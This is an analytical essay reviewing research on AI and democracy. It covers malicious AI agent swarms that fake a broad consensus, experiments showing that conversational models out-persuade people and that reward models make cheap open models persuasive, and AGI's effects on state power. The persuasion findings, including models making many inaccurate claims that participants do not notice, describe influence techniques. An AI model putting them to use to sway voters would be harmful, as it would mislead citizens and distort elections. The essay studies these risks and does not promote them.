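In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues assume more capable systems. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. Such a swarm also needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

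Some of these abilities were already in use by 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, much as hostile states do in the UK government's Slow Burn scenario.

| Ability | Whose argument needs it | Evidence that it exists |
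|---|---|---|
| Persuasive messages and realistic fakes | Summerfield and colleagues | Campaigns and hoaxers used both by 2024 |
| Conversations with many voters at once | Both groups | Reported use by 2026 |
| Agents with memory that plan and work together | Schroeder and colleagues | Working research systems |
| Thousands of convincing accounts run by one person | Schroeder and colleagues | A projection from those systems |
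| Millions of small experiments on what people respond to | Schroeder and colleagues | A projection |

Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections, and they say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. The real operations they describe are simpler than a swarm. For example, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the copies as training data.

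The central danger in their account is a false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm could make a few operators look like a broad movement. It could also damage the collective judgement of real voters, which is accurate only if their errors are largely independent. If n people make equally uncertain estimates and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

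n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, this is about ten people. The swarm would not need to convince everyone of one falsehood. It would be enough for many people to draw on the same planted sources. Whether a swarm could raise the correlation that much among real voters is unknown.

Past influence operations give reason to doubt that AI-run ones would sway many voters. When Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted Twitter users in 2016, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that relying on human staff made the operation slower and more expensive, and that the operation also aimed to spread distrust. AI would remove the staffing limit, but thousands of new accounts would still have to find an audience.

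### Does a larger model persuade better?

Experiments can directly test whether more capable AI is better at changing political opinions, which is one step in these arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

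Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

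The largest model was trained with more than 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest, so the researchers could compare the effect of scale with that of other changes. Post-training is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. The reward model in the table is a second AI that predicts which of at least 12 possible replies will change the person's mind most.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
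|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the computation, models with identical post-training | 1.8 |
| Ten times the computation, models with their developers' own post-training | 0.3 (not reliably above zero) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with that of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to developers' finished models | 0.6 |
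| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Scale does matter when everything else is equal. Across all models, the expected gain from raising computation from C₁ to C₂ is

1.59 × log₁₀(C₂/C₁)

points. To match the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation, which would take more than three and a half years if computation grew fourfold a year. The OECD's largest training run for 2030 would use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's, or about 1,000 times as much as GPT-4.5's by the researchers' estimate. The formula gives a gain of 4.8 points over GPT-4.5, if the trend holds that far beyond the data.

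Among the best models, persuasion depended more on training and prompting than on size. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is weaker evidence for this than the other tests, because OpenAI did not disclose everything it had changed. Adding a reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model, which could run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign would therefore not need the best model, and a company would not prevent this kind of persuasion by withholding its best model.

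The most persuasive models made the largest number of checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Accuracy often fell. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims.

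### AI against professional persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit of what is possible, and that AI's greater speed didn't matter for most tasks.

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI and people, including skilled persuaders, in 18,978 conversations. AI changed political opinions by about 13 points. It outperformed ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

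The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it match the debaters' speed and length. It normally answered within a second and wrote 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12. So Narayanan and Kapoor may have been right that people argue about as well as anyone can at a human pace, but speed mattered a great deal in written conversation.

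In another test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because small gifts to charity cost people little, so the result doesn't settle their prediction about actions that require a larger sacrifice. That prediction offers little reassurance about elections, however, because changing a vote requires almost no immediate sacrifice.

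These results also suggest that AI has not improved at persuasion as fast as at software engineering. The 2025 experiments implied that the best combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by 15.9 points. The 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did not exceed that, although the time horizon for software tasks had grown more than fivefold. The comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed, but it fits the view that people can absorb only a limited amount of argument.

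### From a changed opinion to an election result

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders. They also detected no effect on donations about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

Timing and reach therefore matter as much as skill. In an invented example, a campaign gets 5% of voters to have such a conversation, and each point of changed opinion leads one in a hundred of them to switch their vote. That switching rate is probably generous. Conversations just before the election would raise the campaign's vote share by about 0.6 points, enough to decide a close contest, while conversations the previous winter would raise it by about 0.1 points. An opponent using the same AI could cancel either gain.

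Reaching even 5% could be hard. The participants were paid volunteers, and half of the opinion conversations in the first experiment lasted at least 14 minutes. Few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that much time. People already spend that long with general-purpose assistants, though, and the companies that build these assistants decide which positions the assistants will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this control could give the suppliers of persuasive AI political power even if every campaign had equal access to the technology.

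Voters may not be able to protect themselves from false claims by noticing them. In experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. If this holds outside experiments, the quality of information in an AI-assisted campaign will depend mainly on the people who build and instruct the systems.

### The corridor between two kinds of state

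In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) examine AI that could do the work of government. They assume "Expert AGI", which performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but not physical ones. In the introduction, however, they use a higher standard, AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making.

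They take their framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. A free country needs a capable state and a society strong enough to restrain it, and new technology can upset the balance.

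Bullock and colleagues describe three ways AGI could push a country out of the corridor. The first is by reducing officials' discretion. A caseworker can excuse a late application or refuse to carry out an unjust order. Software that decided every case could be more consistent, but it would also give whoever set its rules more direct control over each decision.

The second channel is the structure of the bureaucracy. Separate departments could become one connected system that shares data and makes decisions across the whole government. Such a system could fix problems that no department can solve alone. It could also let a government monitor people continuously, because far more of their lives would be searchable by officials.

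The third is democratic feedback, the way citizens' wishes reach the government. A member of parliament now represents tens of thousands of people and hears from few of them. AGI could collect and compare everyone's views, and personal agents could negotiate for people who lack the time or knowledge to do so themselves. But citizens would then depend on whoever designed the system to report their views faithfully.

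The same technology could weaken the state. Companies or movements made up of thousands of AI agents might organise people and provide services better than public bodies do. If citizens turned to them instead, the government could lose legitimacy and, eventually, the ability to enforce its laws.

In simplified form, the argument concerns the ratio of the state's capacity, S, to society's power, P. A country stays in the corridor while S/P remains between two limits. If AGI doubles both, the ratio stays the same. If it triples S but only doubles P, the ratio rises by half. The outcome therefore depends on which side adopts AI faster and for what purposes, not on AGI's abilities alone.

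Bullock and colleagues' evidence suggests that the state may be slower. In one trial, a fraud-detection model flagged firms that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. This makes the absent Leviathan more likely at first. But a determined ruler might adopt AI faster for policing than for tax collection. Neither S nor P has an agreed scale, so the framework is better for organising the risks than for judging which is more likely.

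Bullock and colleagues defend the level of AI capability they assume. They cite the steady gains from larger models, rapid progress on benchmarks and an estimate that much larger training runs will be feasible by 2030, and they advise governments to prepare for near-AGI within a decade. AI progress in mathematics and software since then has supported their case. Their evidence is weaker that AI could handle the judgement and negotiation that take up much of an official's day, and weaker still on how soon ministries would hand those tasks to AI.

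### When rulers no longer need citizens

Like Kulveit and colleagues, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people, and so weaken citizens' bargaining power. In his account, however, an elite gains while everyone else loses. After the Industrial Revolution, governments built welfare states largely to prevent socialist revolutions. If AI and humanoid robots supplied the labour and the soldiers, elites would have less reason to pay for public education and no incentive to support a basic income for the people AI had displaced.

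Carvalho adds two mechanisms. A few AI companies could absorb much of the world economy with the help of governments that fear foreign rivals. People might also stop learning difficult skills once they expected AI to outperform them, so human abilities would decline as AI improved.

Carvalho wrote in January 2025 that people expected AGI in under five years. He takes this date mostly from others, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and does not assess it in detail. He chose the scenario for its severity. He calls it a tail risk and accepts that progress may slow, leaving AI with effects like those of earlier automation.

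Carvalho describes AI as automating cognitive tasks, not physical ones, but his argument about bargaining power, like Forethought's, also depends on capable robots. Without them, AGI would weaken the bargaining power of lawyers and accountants and might increase that of electricians.

Carvalho's outcome also requires the elite to disable or capture elections, which AI capability alone does not ensure. It therefore matters again who controls the police and the army. Most pensioners no longer work or serve in armies, but democracies still pay them large sums, partly because they vote. Citizens who lost their economic importance could likewise keep their political power for as long as elections decided who governed.

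Evidence on open-weight models affects only one of Carvalho's three mechanisms, in which a few companies dominate the economy. They will find that harder if rivals can match the best models within months. Carvalho points out that the other two mechanisms do not depend on how far ahead the leading companies are. Cheap AGI available to everyone could still make most workers unnecessary.

### Conclusions that would survive a plateau

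Suppose AI's abilities stayed at the level of late 2026 while people continued to find uses for them.

| Conclusion | Does it hold in a plateau? |
|---|---|
| AI can change political opinions in written conversation | Yes |
| Cheap fakes and mass filings can disrupt elections | Yes |
| Swarms can imitate a popular movement | Probably, but the effect on voters is unknown |
| Software can take over officials' discretion | For routine decisions |
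| A government can run as one connected AI system | Only if AI becomes more reliable |
| Private groups with AI agents can displace the state | Probably needs AGI |
| Rulers can do without citizens' work | Needs AGI and capable robots |

The threats to information depend least on further AI progress, so a government has little reason to wait for evidence about AGI before it protects voter rolls or requires platforms to look for coordinated accounts. These threats could grow even if AI capabilities plateaued, because campaigns could still collect more conversations, train better reward models and learn which instructions work. Defenders would also gain time, because coordinated accounts would no longer become more sophisticated every few months.

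Administration is harder to classify by AI capability. A ministry could automate many simple decisions with existing AI, which would remove some of the caseworker's discretion that Bullock and colleagues describe. But an agent that completes a long task only about half the time could not safely run a department. Most of the administrative half of the corridor argument depends on reliability more than on general intelligence. A narrow system that handled benefits or tax cases reliably could put the same pressure on a free society without being AGI.
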